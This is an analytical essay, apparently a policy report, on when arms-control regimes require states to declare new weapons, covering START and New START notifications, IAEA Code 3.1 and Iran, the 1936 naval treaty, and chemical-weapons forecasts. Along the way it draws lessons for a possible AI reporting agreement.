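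Some weapons, though, may stop working once a rival knows about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these "clandestine capabilities" and distinguish them from weapons such as tanks, which work even when a rival knows about them. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told Moscow, the Soviet navy took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. A method of disabling missiles through a software flaw would be even easier to lose, because the missiles' owner could repair the flaw.

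*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) explains when states voluntarily disclose secret military capabilities. Green and Long assume that disclosure brings political gains, such as deterring a rival, while secrecy preserves the capability for war. They conclude that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could develop a replacement and if it doubts that the rival can respond effectively. In 1983, for example, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The method of interception was not unique, and changing their procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet forces.

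This theory covers voluntary disclosures, which have a credibility problem. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently let Moscow learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about how. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* treats disclosure as a way to compete with rivals, which a government could even use to make them spend money on countermeasures. A neighbour that receives an unexpected announcement of a new weapon is right to ask why it has come now. A compulsory trigger helps because the declaring state no longer chooses when to disclose.

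Earlier reporting would not help with the most fragile capabilities, because declaring them would in effect mean giving them up. States would either refuse to join or leave these capabilities out of their declarations. A drafter is better off openly excluding them than writing a duty that every party expects the others to break.

### Cancelled programmes and unusable weapons

Early declarations would include many projects that never reach the forces, as happened with the M-10 Booker and most of the Constellation frigates. This seems a minor objection, since a state could send a short correction when it cancels or cuts a programme. The main cost would fall on a rival that had already spent money on a response. The correction would also have to be compulsory, because a state could otherwise leave a cancelled programme in its declaration to look stronger.

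Earlier reporting would also burden some states more than others. American budget documents already name most large programmes, so the United States would reveal little new by reporting during development, while a more secretive state would reveal more. Coe and Vaynman note that during the Cold War the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage, and that it favoured co-operative monitoring, which the Soviet Union resisted.

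The last argument for waiting is that only fielded weapons can hurt anyone. This is nearly true, and it justifies concentrating on a neighbour's weapons in service when a state fears an attack next month, but not when it is deciding what to develop over the next ten years. The argument also depends on weapons entering service in the ordinary way. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979, put it in storage and had built five more by 1990. A rule that required reporting only on delivery to a military unit might never have covered them.

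### Time to respond, and time to attack

Earlier reporting gives rivals time to respond. This is the purpose of a warning, but it is also the main danger, because a rival might use the time to destroy a weapon that would greatly change the balance of power.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model a state deciding whether to invest in a weapon that would shift power quickly and substantially, when its adversary can attack before the weapon is ready. If the adversary can see the decision perfectly, the state expects that investing would provoke an attack, so it doesn't invest and peace prevails. If the investment can go undetected, the state is tempted to present the finished weapon as a fait accompli, and the adversary, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

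This supports transparency more directly than it supports declarations. Peace in the model depends on a threat that works because the state cannot hide its programmes. A state that can still hide them will declare the ones it thinks it can safely admit to. An early duty to declare would come close to producing the model's peace only if other states had a good chance of catching omissions.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that may invest in nuclear weapons while another state observes its efforts and progress imperfectly and bargains with it. Without a deal, the observer waits and attacks only when the weapon seems imminent. Because the timing of the programme's advances and of the observer's discoveries is random, the model produces both surprise acquisitions and "mistaken" wars. Once the state has the weapon, the two sides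 settle without war. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) summarises the paper as finding that a programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence alone.

If that is right, the most dangerous time to declare a decisive weapon is shortly before it is finished. A rival has little reason to attack when the programme has just begun, and once the weapon is fielded it is too late for an attack to prevent anything. But if an early declaration includes an expected completion date, the rival also learns how long it has to attack. For weapons of this kind, a drafter might ask states to declare the programme's existence and purpose but not the date, though this would make the warning somewhat less useful.

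Early disclosure also leaves more room for a bargain, but the chance of a deal does not fall steadily as a programme advances. Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or seems close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will turn down an early offer and keep working.

Openness has not reliably protected nuclear programmes. The introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than ten military strikes on such programmes and notes that many of the targets were "peaceful" and under international safeguards. Models of preventive war may still exaggerate the danger. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that they overpredict war because they assume states can foresee shifts in power, which in practice states have to estimate. The danger is also much smaller for most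 weapons in the conventional registers, since a state is unlikely to start a war to stop a neighbour from fielding an improved howitzer.

### Worst-case guessing and technology races

Supporters of early reporting expect it to reduce worst-case guessing about rivals, and their favourite example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated in 1957 that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When Washington learned the true number in 1961, the Soviet Union had four and the United States had 40.

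Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race, but the dates suggest that disclosure alone would have had less effect. The United States had over 1,000 such missiles by 1965, and it built most of them after discovering its mistake in 1961. Better information might still have stopped the programme from gathering momentum if it had come in 1957. Khrushchev's boasts also show that a state can use unverified early declarations to exaggerate.

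The same article includes a formal model of a race between two states to develop a powerful and dangerous technology. The states start with different research capabilities, and each decides how much effort to divert from speed to safety. The winner uses the technology and, if it neglected safety, may cause a disaster that harms both states equally. The model compares a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. It also varies "decisiveness", meaning how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race. When decisiveness is low, as in an uncertain field, the weaker state may win by luck.

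A small example shows why public information can help or hurt. In this extreme case, the better performer always wins, and each state considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The leader's capability is 1. Each unit a state spends on safety reduces its performance by one unit, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's spending on safety.

Under the model's formula, each state devotes half its capability to safety if capabilities are secret. A leader with a capability of 1 therefore puts 0.5 into safety, wins, and runs a 50% risk of disaster, regardless of the rival's capability. If capabilities are public and the rival's is 0.9, the rival puts nothing into safety and performs at 0.9. The leader must match that to stay ahead, which leaves only 0.1 for safety and raises the risk to 90%. If the rival is weak, the leader can put much more into safety and still stay ahead.

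| Rival's capability | Risk of disaster if capabilities are secret | Risk of disaster if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 20% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous. When decisiveness is low, public information is safer than private information, because weak states see that they are behind and stop cutting corners. When decisiveness and hostility are both high, public information can be more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with early research and high decisiveness with the final stages, so they favour making information public early and keeping it private later.

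That is nearly the opposite of current practice for conventional weapons. In the model, reporting at entry into service does no harm because the race is already over. The time to avoid reporting is just before completion, which is also when Bas and Coe consider the risk of attack greatest.

I would not base a treaty on this result alone. Nobody can measure decisiveness during a real race, and the article concedes that it is hard to quantify. The model also fixes in advance what each state knows, so it cannot represent states that choose what to disclose, or that lie. The article's historical cases are suggestive. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. But Sputnik was a public triumph, and a line in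 an annual declaration would probably have caused much less alarm.

### Arms control impact statements

The remaining argument for early reporting is that governments can stop or change a programme more easily before much money and many careers have gone into it. The United States tried to act on this at home. From November 1975, section 36 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act required the executive branch to give Congress arms control impact statements explaining how proposed weapons would affect arms control.

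A request for money triggered the duty to report. The law covered every programme for nuclear weapons or their delivery vehicles, from research to modernisation. It also covered other weapons programmes if they would cost more than $250 million in total or $50 million in a year. The National Security Council, which co-ordinates policy for the president, could add cheaper programmes on the advice of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). The reports were meant for members of Congress voting on the budget, and no other state had a right to receive them.

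Elmer Staats, then head of GAO, reviewed the first two years of arms control statements in *Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement* (Staats, 1977). He found that the first statements arrived in August 1976, after Congress had authorised the defence budget. An ACDA official estimated about 70 programmes might legally need statements, but the government sent 16, most no longer than a paragraph. In January 1977 it sent 26, with a list of 76 other programmes that it said had no obvious impact. The Congressional Research Service thought about half of those 76 needed statements too.

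The agencies could not agree on how early to start. The Pentagon wanted to exempt research that had no application yet. ACDA wanted to raise concerns early enough to shape a programme, and Staats largely took its side, reasoning that harmful features are often harder to remedy once engineers have settled on them. The House committee's report on the bill supported both positions in different places.

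The cost thresholds were also a problem because they covered routine purchases of ammunition and could miss a cheap chemical or biological weapon. They gave officials a reason to split a large programme into smaller ones, although Staats saw no deliberate evasion of this kind. GAO's *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements* (1978) counted 300 budget lines that met the criteria.

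The people who knew most about a weapon had the least reason to describe its drawbacks. "Congress asked us to shoot ourselves in the foot," one defence official told GAO. Some ACDA staff found that the Pentagon had become more guarded. Officials who used to answer questions by telephone now wanted a meeting to discuss why ACDA was asking, and sometimes let its analysts read a document but not take notes. States reporting under an international rule would have the same incentives, and rival governments would be reading their reports.

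The statements seem to have had very little effect in those years. State Department officials told GAO that the statements had given Congress no new information and raised no issue the government had not already considered. The statements did record some useful facts early. The unclassified January 1977 statement on the air-launched cruise missile gave 1980 as the date for an operational capability and acknowledged that other states would find the missile's range difficult to verify. That is about three years' notice, far more than a Vienna Document deployment plan provides.

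The White House promised improvements, including a larger role for ACDA and common criteria for choosing programmes. In 1978 Congress widened the discretionary category to "technology with potential military application", which settled an argument over whether civilian technology could qualify. Congress abolished the assessments in 1994. Agencies must still give the Secretary of State full and timely access to information about programmes that meet the old criteria, whose dollar thresholds have not changed since 1975.

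## Earlier reporting at testing and production: the strategic arms treaties

Two treaties required the United States and Russia to tell each other about a new long-range nuclear missile while engineers were still testing it, which was earlier than European states had to report a new tank. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first treaty, START I, in July 1991, and it expired in December 2009. New START replaced it in February 2011 and lasted until February 2026.

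Both treaties capped the number of weapons each side could have. New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. A cap works only if the parties agree on when a weapon under construction starts to count toward it. The CFE Treaty had excluded anything still in manufacture or research. The strategic arms treaties instead started counting at a specified event during production.

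### When a new weapon began to count

Article III of New START, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, set a separate trigger for each item.

| Item | Event that made it subject to the treaty |
|---|---|
| Land-based or submarine-launched missile | It first leaves a production facility |
| Mobile missile launcher | It first leaves a production facility |
| Silo launcher | Workers first install and close the silo door |
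| Submarine launcher | The submarine first enters the water |
| Nuclear-armed heavy bomber | The airframe first leaves the assembly building |

All of these events happen or end outdoors, so a satellite can photograph them. They also come before the weapon is usable. A newly launched submarine has no missiles aboard and has yet to undergo trials, but its launch tubes counted from the day it entered the water. The silo trigger comes later in the process, when the door closes after the digging and concreting are finished.

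New START required each state to report most changes to its declared forces within five days, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the US government's explanation of the treaty for the Senate. The two sides also exchanged a complete update of the database every six months.

### Notice before a missile leaves the factory

A state had to notify the other at least 48 hours before a solid-fuelled missile left the plant, giving the missile's type, its serial number (the treaty's "unique identifier") and the name and co-ordinates of the factory. The other side could then point a satellite at the factory gate on the day the missile was due to leave. Article X of the treaty forbade both sides to interfere with each other's satellites or to use concealment that impeded verification.

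The photograph was the first check. The missile then had to be listed in the database at a declared site, and no journey between sites could last more than 30 days. Inspectors who later visited a storage depot could read the serial numbers on the missiles and compare them with the reports. If they found a number missing from the reports, the owner would have had to explain how the missile left the factory.

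New START probably applied the 48-hour notice to solid-fuelled missiles because they suit mobile launchers, which are hard to find once they have driven off. START I had gone further by letting inspectors monitor the gates of plants that made mobile missiles. New START ended that monitoring, and the notice partly replaced it at lower cost.

The 48-hour notice was meant to keep the missile count accurate. It is almost useless as a warning, because no government can do much about a missile in two days, so the clause would not suit an agreement meant to give early warning.

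### Prototypes and new types

The treaty's rules on prototypes gave much longer warning. New START defined a prototype as a missile of a new type that the state had launched no more than 20 times and had not deployed. Prototypes did not count towards the three limits, so according to the US analysis, a state could alter or cancel a programme before its missiles began to count. The state still had to report prototypes and give each one a serial number, and it could not keep them at submarine bases or at the maintenance facilities of missile bases.

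The first report was due within five days of the first prototype's arrival at a declared facility, such as a test range, and had to help the other side tell the prototype from existing missiles. The second report, due after the 20th flight test or 30 days before deployment, gave the missile's number of stages, weight, length and diameter. The other side therefore got early notice of a new missile and, later, a description based on one that had flown.

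If a state flies a new missile four times a year, it reaches the 20th flight after about five years. When the other side receives the technical data at that point, it has known about the missile for at least that long. A state in a hurry might deploy the missile after six flights, and the other side would then receive the data only 30 days before deployment. That is still earlier than the Vienna Document requires, since it allows a state to supply the data for a new tank on the day it first deploys one.

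The 20-flight limit also prevented a state from calling a missile a prototype indefinitely. An AI agreement would need a similar limit, perhaps a maximum number of days in internal use, for a developer that never declares its model finished.

If a state abandoned a prototype, it also had to report that decision and its date. This was a fairly simple way to handle declared weapons that never entered service. The remaining prototypes stayed subject to the treaty until the state eliminated them.

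States also had to exhibit each new type so that the other side's inspectors could see its distinguishing features and confirm its measurements. The host chose the time and place. Under START I, the exhibition had to take place 15 to 30 days after the report declaring the new type, and that report was due at least 30 days before deployment. The other side therefore saw the missile no later than the day it was deployed, whereas the Vienna Document allows up to a year after deployment.

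New START required exhibitions of some weapons that START I had not. The United States never had to exhibit its B-2A stealth bomber under START I, although the treaty listed it, and Russia's RS-24 missile was a prototype under that treaty. New START required both to be exhibited within 60 days of its entry into force, before inspections could begin.

### What START I required

START I required more information, and some of it earlier. Its *Protocol on Notifications* required a state to report the first prototype of any missile at least 48 hours before it left the plant. The report had to include the missile's dimensions, its launch weight and the greatest weight it could deliver over a set distance (11,000 kilometres for a land-based missile), so the other side received a performance figure before the missile had flown.

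Construction also triggered reports. A state had to report a new silo within five days of starting to dig, and a new missile factory 90 days before the first missile left it. For a new long-range nuclear cruise missile carried by bombers, it could choose to report either within five days of the first missile leaving the factory or at least six months before the first one reached a bomber base. The second option let a state avoid revealing its factory's timetable while still giving the other side half a year's warning.

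By 1 February each year, each side also sent the numbers of weapons it planned to have deployed at the end of that year. The plans were not binding, but a state that expected to exceed its figure for any type had to send a correction at least 30 days in advance. The Vienna Document has no such rule for its deployment plans.

Each side had to announce every flight of a long-range ballistic missile, including prototypes and missiles that carried satellites into space. A separate 1988 agreement already required notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warhead would land. START I added the radio frequencies on which the missile would transmit its telemetry, the measurements that engineers use to follow a test flight. Analysts in the other country could use figures such as acceleration to work out how much the missile could carry.

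The state that conducted the test then gave the other side tapes of the telemetry. If the tapes were incomplete or unreadable, the recipient had 60 days to complain. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, a state could use the treaty's allowance for encrypted telemetry on only one existing type of missile at a time. These rules let the other side learn from a test flight as well as observe it.

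Most of this information was for governments only. An annex barred each side from publishing the text of the other's notifications and kept the details of many activities confidential for at least three months. Evidently, a state can more easily accept a demanding reporting duty when the reports go to one recipient.

New START kept the general structure but relaxed several rules, since the two presidents had asked for a simpler and cheaper system.

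| Subject | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype of a missile | Report 48 hours before it leaves the plant | Same if solid-fuelled; otherwise within five days of arrival at a declared facility |
| New silo | Counts when digging and concreting end, or 12 months after digging starts if earlier | Counts when the door is in place and closed |
| Flight data | Tapes from flight tests, with limits on encryption | Data from at most five launches a year |
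| New kind of long-range weapon | Report within 30 days of first flight test | No automatic report |

The change to flight data was larger than it appears in the table. Under New START, the two sides had to agree each year how many launches to share data on. The launching state then chose which ones, so it could leave out the missile that most interested the other side.

### New kinds of weapon and the case of Avangard

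A list of missiles, submarines and bombers does not cover other kinds of weapon, so START I required states to report "new kinds" within 30 days of the first flight test, unless the two sides had already discussed the weapon. According to the US analysis, which drew on the negotiating record, only the first test as a means of delivering a weapon counted. A state could therefore fly "proof of concept" tests without reporting them, and the developer decided which tests those were.

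New START replaced the automatic report with a right to raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body that normally met at least twice a year. Either side could do so if it believed that a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging. According to the US analysis, the owner of a long-range, non-nuclear weapon that it regarded as outside the treaty would have to try to resolve the dispute in the commission but would not have to delay deployment. The treaty's text on new kinds does not provide for a delay in other cases either. A state therefore had to learn of a weapon by its own means before it could use the procedure, and it might still be discussing the weapon when the other side fielded it.

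Russia's Avangard is a glider that separates from a missile and manoeuvres towards its target at very high speed. Russia put it on the SS-19, an old missile that New START already covered. The treaty identified new types of missile by physical features such as length, and it counted warheads regardless of kind. An SS-19 carrying Avangard therefore counted as an existing type of missile with one warhead, even though the glider was new.

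In May 2019, American officials told the Senate that Russia was developing new kinds of strategic arms that would not count under New START, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Russia replied that two of its new systems, Avangard and the heavy missile Sarmat, did count. It was willing to discuss others, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon, but argued that the treaty would have to be amended to cover them.

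Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019, a few weeks before the first two were due to go on combat duty. It presented the visit as a way to keep the treaty viable. The treaty may also have required the visit, because it called for exhibitions of new variants and Russia seems to have declared Avangard a new variant of the SS-19. The inspectors may not have seen much, since the host was allowed to cover warheads.

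President Vladimir Putin had already presented Avangard in a televised speech in March 2018, more than a year and a half before the exhibition. The exhibition added confirmation through official channels that Russia accepted the system as subject to the treaty. That confirmation mattered to American officials deciding whether to extend New START, but it gave them very little extra time to prepare.

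The Sarmat missile raised a different difficulty, which was deciding when the first prototype existed. In December 2017, Russia began ejection tests, which throw the missile out of its silo to check the launch mechanism. If the test object was a prototype, Russia had to report it when it reached the test range, but if it was only a model built for ejection, the report could wait for a complete missile. "First prototype" is a less precise trigger than it looks because engineers build a series of increasingly complete test articles, and the developer knows best which one qualifies.

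### Where development begins

The 1972 ABM Treaty needed an even earlier dividing line. Article V, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, committed each side "not to develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. The treaty did not define "develop", which could have been read broadly enough to cover a physicist's calculations.

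Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the word meant the ban began when a prototype or rough working model moved from the laboratory to field testing. Laboratory work remained legal, even on a weapon that neither side was allowed to deploy. An important reason was that satellites and other national technical means could not detect work inside a laboratory, so neither side could have checked a ban on it. Smith added that the Soviet negotiators understood the word the same way.

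The negotiators thus required reporting from the stage that other states could observe, although a laboratory may solve the hardest problems before anything reaches a test range. The same reasoning would make AI reporting start late, because developers train models indoors and outsiders may notice nothing until release. Earlier reporting would require some other way to observe what happens in a data centre.

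The definition was challenged in the 1980s, when President Ronald Reagan wanted to develop missile defences in space. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* supported the programme and accepted that development essentially begins with testing. But it argued that the treaty's limits covered only the technologies of 1972, which would have left the United States free to develop and test newer ones. Congress refused to fund tests that the stricter reading of the treaty prohibited. The distinction between laboratory work and field testing held up reasonably well, and the dispute was over which technologies it applied to.

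A rule on testing can also apply to a weapon years before a rule on deployment would. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from possessing, producing or flight-testing land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a cruise missile later identified as the 9M729. American officials first said in 2017 that Russia had deployed the missile. If the treaty had banned only deployment, the United States would have had no violation to allege in the meantime.

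The case also shows how a state can work around a rule on tests. The INF Treaty allowed long flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. On this account, each flight could pass as legal on its own, and only someone who knew that both used the same missile could see the breach. Russia denied the violation and said the missile's range was under 500 kilometres. The earlier detection did not save the treaty, which ended in August 2019 when the United States withdrew.

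### What ended in February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending its limits and the legal duties to report missiles leaving factories, declare prototypes, exhibit new types and admit inspectors. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and most notifications stopped after Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The expiry did not in itself end the duty to announce missile launches, which rests on the separate 1988 agreement.

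No treaty has replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast episode recorded that week, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, found little progress when the six months ended. According to the article, Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main provisions for a time, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the paper that the two governments were holding no dialogue.

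The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the presidents set no timetable.

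China has less reason than the United States or Russia to accept a cap. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 for each of the other two. A duty only to declare new weapons would avoid the argument over numbers, but the joint statement did not propose one.

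## Reporting at the decision to build or during research: nuclear, naval, chemical and biological rules

The strategic arms treaties required a report once a missile existed. Other regimes have required one earlier, when the decision is made to build a plant or a ship, when production of a chemical is planned, or during research. The nuclear rule is the most useful for a drafter, because states made the report due years earlier and one of them then tried to return to the later deadline.

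### Nuclear plants and Code 3.1

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), every party without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency. The agreement sets out general principles, and a more technical document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, contains the details. Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements specifies when a state must supply design information on a new facility. Inspectors use this information to decide where to put cameras, seals and measuring points, and they later visit the plant to check that it matches its description.

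The 1976 version required the information "normally" at least 180 days before the facility was due to first receive nuclear material. An enrichment plant can make fuel for reactors or, if it runs for longer, material for bombs. If a country took six years to build one, the old rule let it say nothing for the first five and a half. Acton (2009) explains in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* that this left the IAEA too little time to plan and prepare its safeguards.

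The old rule also allowed a state to build a plant in secret until six months before it began operating. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT party, had been running a large undeclared programme. The IAEA's governing board changed the rule in 1992.

The modified Code 3.1 requires a state to provide design information as soon as it decides to construct a facility or authorises construction, whichever comes first. This first report can be short because fuller information follows during project definition, preliminary design, construction and commissioning. For the six-year plant, the rule extends the notice from six months to six years.

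States accepted this change by exchanging letters with the IAEA. According to Acton, every non-nuclear-weapon state with significant nuclear activities had agreed to it by 2009. Most of them probably gave up very little. A government that wants a power reactor has to choose a site, hire a supplier and raise money long before any fuel arrives, so the IAEA could already learn about most new reactors from the press. The change mattered mainly for the few states that wanted to keep a plant secret.

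Code 3.1 applies to facilities, so it does not cover research that needs no new facility. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that most NPT parties have brought into force, requires reporting at an earlier stage. States must declare nuclear fuel cycle research that they fund, authorise or control, even if it uses no nuclear material, and describe their general plans for the next ten years.

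### Iran's return to the old rule

In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran did not accept the modified code until February 2003, so it could argue at the time that its report on the plant was not yet due.

In March 2007 Iran told the IAEA that it was suspending the modified code and going back to the 1976 version. On 21 September 2009 it told the agency about a second enrichment plant, near Qom. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad called the plant "perfectly legal". That might have been true under the 1976 version if the plant was still at least 180 days from receiving nuclear material.

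Iran argued that its parliament, the Majlis, had never ratified the change to Code 3.1. The IAEA had answered in 2007 that under Article 39 of the safeguards agreement a state cannot modify the Subsidiary Arrangements on its own, and that the agreement has no mechanism for suspending them. Acton adds that the Majlis never ratified the original arrangements either, or the later changes that Iran accepted as Natanz grew. If ratification were necessary, the 1976 version that Iran wanted to follow would not have bound it either. This objection seems decisive. The IAEA's director general said on 30 September 2009 that Iran had violated its obligations.

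The dates were harder to establish. The United States claimed that Iran had started building the Qom plant before March 2007, when even by Iran's account the modified code still applied. Acton urged the IAEA to check this. But under the modified code, the duty to report began when officials in Tehran decided to build, and outsiders can rarely observe such a decision. A drafter who ties reporting to a decision could add a visible event as a backstop, for example by making the report due at the decision or the start of excavation, whichever comes first.

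Iran resumed applying the modified code under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped on 23 February 2021, when it also stopped carrying out its other commitments under the deal. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes the dispute that followed. In February 2024 Iran wrote that the 1976 version was now its legal obligation and that it would supply information on new facilities "in due time". The agency replied that Iran had accepted the modified code in 2003, that changing it needed the agency's agreement, and that the nuclear deal had no legal effect on the matter. Both sides restated their positions that summer.

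IAEA staff have had to follow Iran's building plans through public statements. In June 2023 Iran's atomic energy organisation indicated on its website that the government had chosen sites for several new reactors. That November a vice-president said that excavation for the main building of one of them would start within days. The agency asked for preliminary designs and received none. It knew about the projects because Iran had announced them, but it lost the chance to examine the designs and check the buildings as they went up.

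The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, dated 27 February 2026, reports that Iran was still the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that did not apply the modified code. Iran had also sent no updated declarations under the Additional Protocol since February 2021. Yet its 22 declared facilities included Karun, a power plant in the early stages of construction with no nuclear material on site, so Iran was evidently willing to declare some plants early when it suited it.

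The same document shows that a declaration is of little use if nobody can check it. On 12 June 2025 Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, in an operation it must have planned long before the notice, and the agency cancelled the visit. More than eight months later, inspectors still had not seen the plant and did not know exactly where it was, whether it was running or whether it held nuclear material.

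### Warships before the keel

The naval powers of the 1930s had no inspectors. They relied on early written reports, combined with a duty to wait before building.

Britain, the United States, France, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India signed a naval treaty in London on 25 March 1936. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, capped battleships at 35,000 tons, aircraft carriers at 23,000 and submarines at 2,000. It also required two reports before work on a ship began. In the first four months of each year, every government had to send the others its building programme, with the number of ships in each category and the calibre of each ship's largest gun. Then, at least four months before laying a ship's keel, it had to send them 15 details about that ship.

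The particulars included displacement, length, beam, draught, engine power, speed, fuel, guns and torpedo tubes. They left out armour, so the other navies could estimate a ship's firepower but not how much damage it could survive.

Under Article 13, no party could lay a ship's keel until four months (120 days, since the treaty defined a month as 30 days) after all the other parties had received both the programme and the particulars. If the builder made an important change to the design before laying the keel, it had to report the change and wait another four months. Other governments therefore had time to object or adjust their own plans before the builder had committed much money or steel. The prospect of a second wait also gave the builder a good reason to send accurate particulars the first time.

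States had moved the reporting deadline earlier here too. Under the 1930 London treaty (official printing, National Library of New Zealand), a government reported its cruisers, destroyers and submarines within one month after laying the keel. The 1936 rule brought the report forward by five months. That is a small gain for ships that take years to build, but the report now arrived while the builder could still change the design cheaply.

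A government also had to report the date on which it laid the keel and, within a month of completing the ship, send the full particulars again as built. Each January it had to report important alterations. If one of its shipyards took an order from a country outside the treaty, it had to report the contract promptly and supply the same particulars as soon as possible. The information stayed confidential until the state that supplied it chose to publish it.

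In an emergency, the treaty also let a government depart from its building programme if it gave prompt notice and stated exactly what it intended to do. The escape clause (National Library of New Zealand copy) then waived the four-month wait, but the government still had to send the particulars before laying any keel. This exception is sensible because a state in a hurry loses no time and the others still learn what it is building. The delegates also signed a protocol (National Library of New Zealand, 1936) expressing the hope that the system would continue after the treaty expired.

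### What Germany declared about the Bismarck

Germany did not sign the 1936 treaty. It had agreed with Britain in 1935 to keep its fleet to 35% of British tonnage, and a second agreement in July 1937 extended the London treaty's limits on ship size and its exchange of information to Germany. By then the battleship Bismarck had been under construction for a year, so the four-month rule never applied to it. Germany reported the ship's displacement as 35,000 tons, exactly the limit, but it was actually about 41,000 tons, or 17% more.

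The British Admiralty knew about the ship but could not measure its displacement, and naval intelligence largely accepted the German figure. Britain designed its King George V class to the 35,000-ton limit. A false report that the recipient believes can do more harm than no report, because a government that receives no report will usually prepare for something worse than the false report describes.

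The list of particulars did make lying harder than a single figure would have. A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so its displacement depends on its length, beam, draught and hull shape. Anyone who can see the slipway can estimate the length and beam, so a government that understates the displacement must also understate the draught or claim an unusually slender hull. With the Bismarck's true length, beam and hull shape, a displacement of 35,000 tons implies a draught about 15% too small (35,000 ÷ 41,000 = 0.85). A careful observer might notice that difference of more than a metre, but only once the ship was afloat with its guns and armour aboard, more than three years after construction began.

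Germany could lie about the Bismarck's weight because other states could not easily measure it, though they could easily see that the ship existed. An early declaration has the same weakness if it describes properties that other states cannot measure until much later. The naval treaty's second set of particulars, due at completion, would have helped only if someone had been allowed aboard to check them.

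Japan had left the London conference in January 1936 and had no obligation to report its shipbuilding. In 1938 Britain, the United States and France asked whether it was building battleships above the limit. Japan refused to say, and they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. They could infer from the refusal that Japan was exceeding the old limit, but not by how much. Japan was building the Yamato, which displaced more than 60,000 tons.

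### Next year's chemical production

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans weapons whose ingredients are also used to make medicines, plastics and pesticides. It sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and closely related chemicals with few peaceful uses, while Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague collects states' declarations and sends inspectors.

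States must report their plants' activities for the past year and their expected activities for the next year. The forecasts have the following thresholds and deadlines.

| Schedule | What a state must forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Activities at the few facilities allowed to make these chemicals | 90 days before the year begins |
| 2 | Plant sites expecting to make, process or use more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 60 days before the year begins |
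| 3 | Plant sites expecting to make more than 30 tonnes | 60 days before the year begins |

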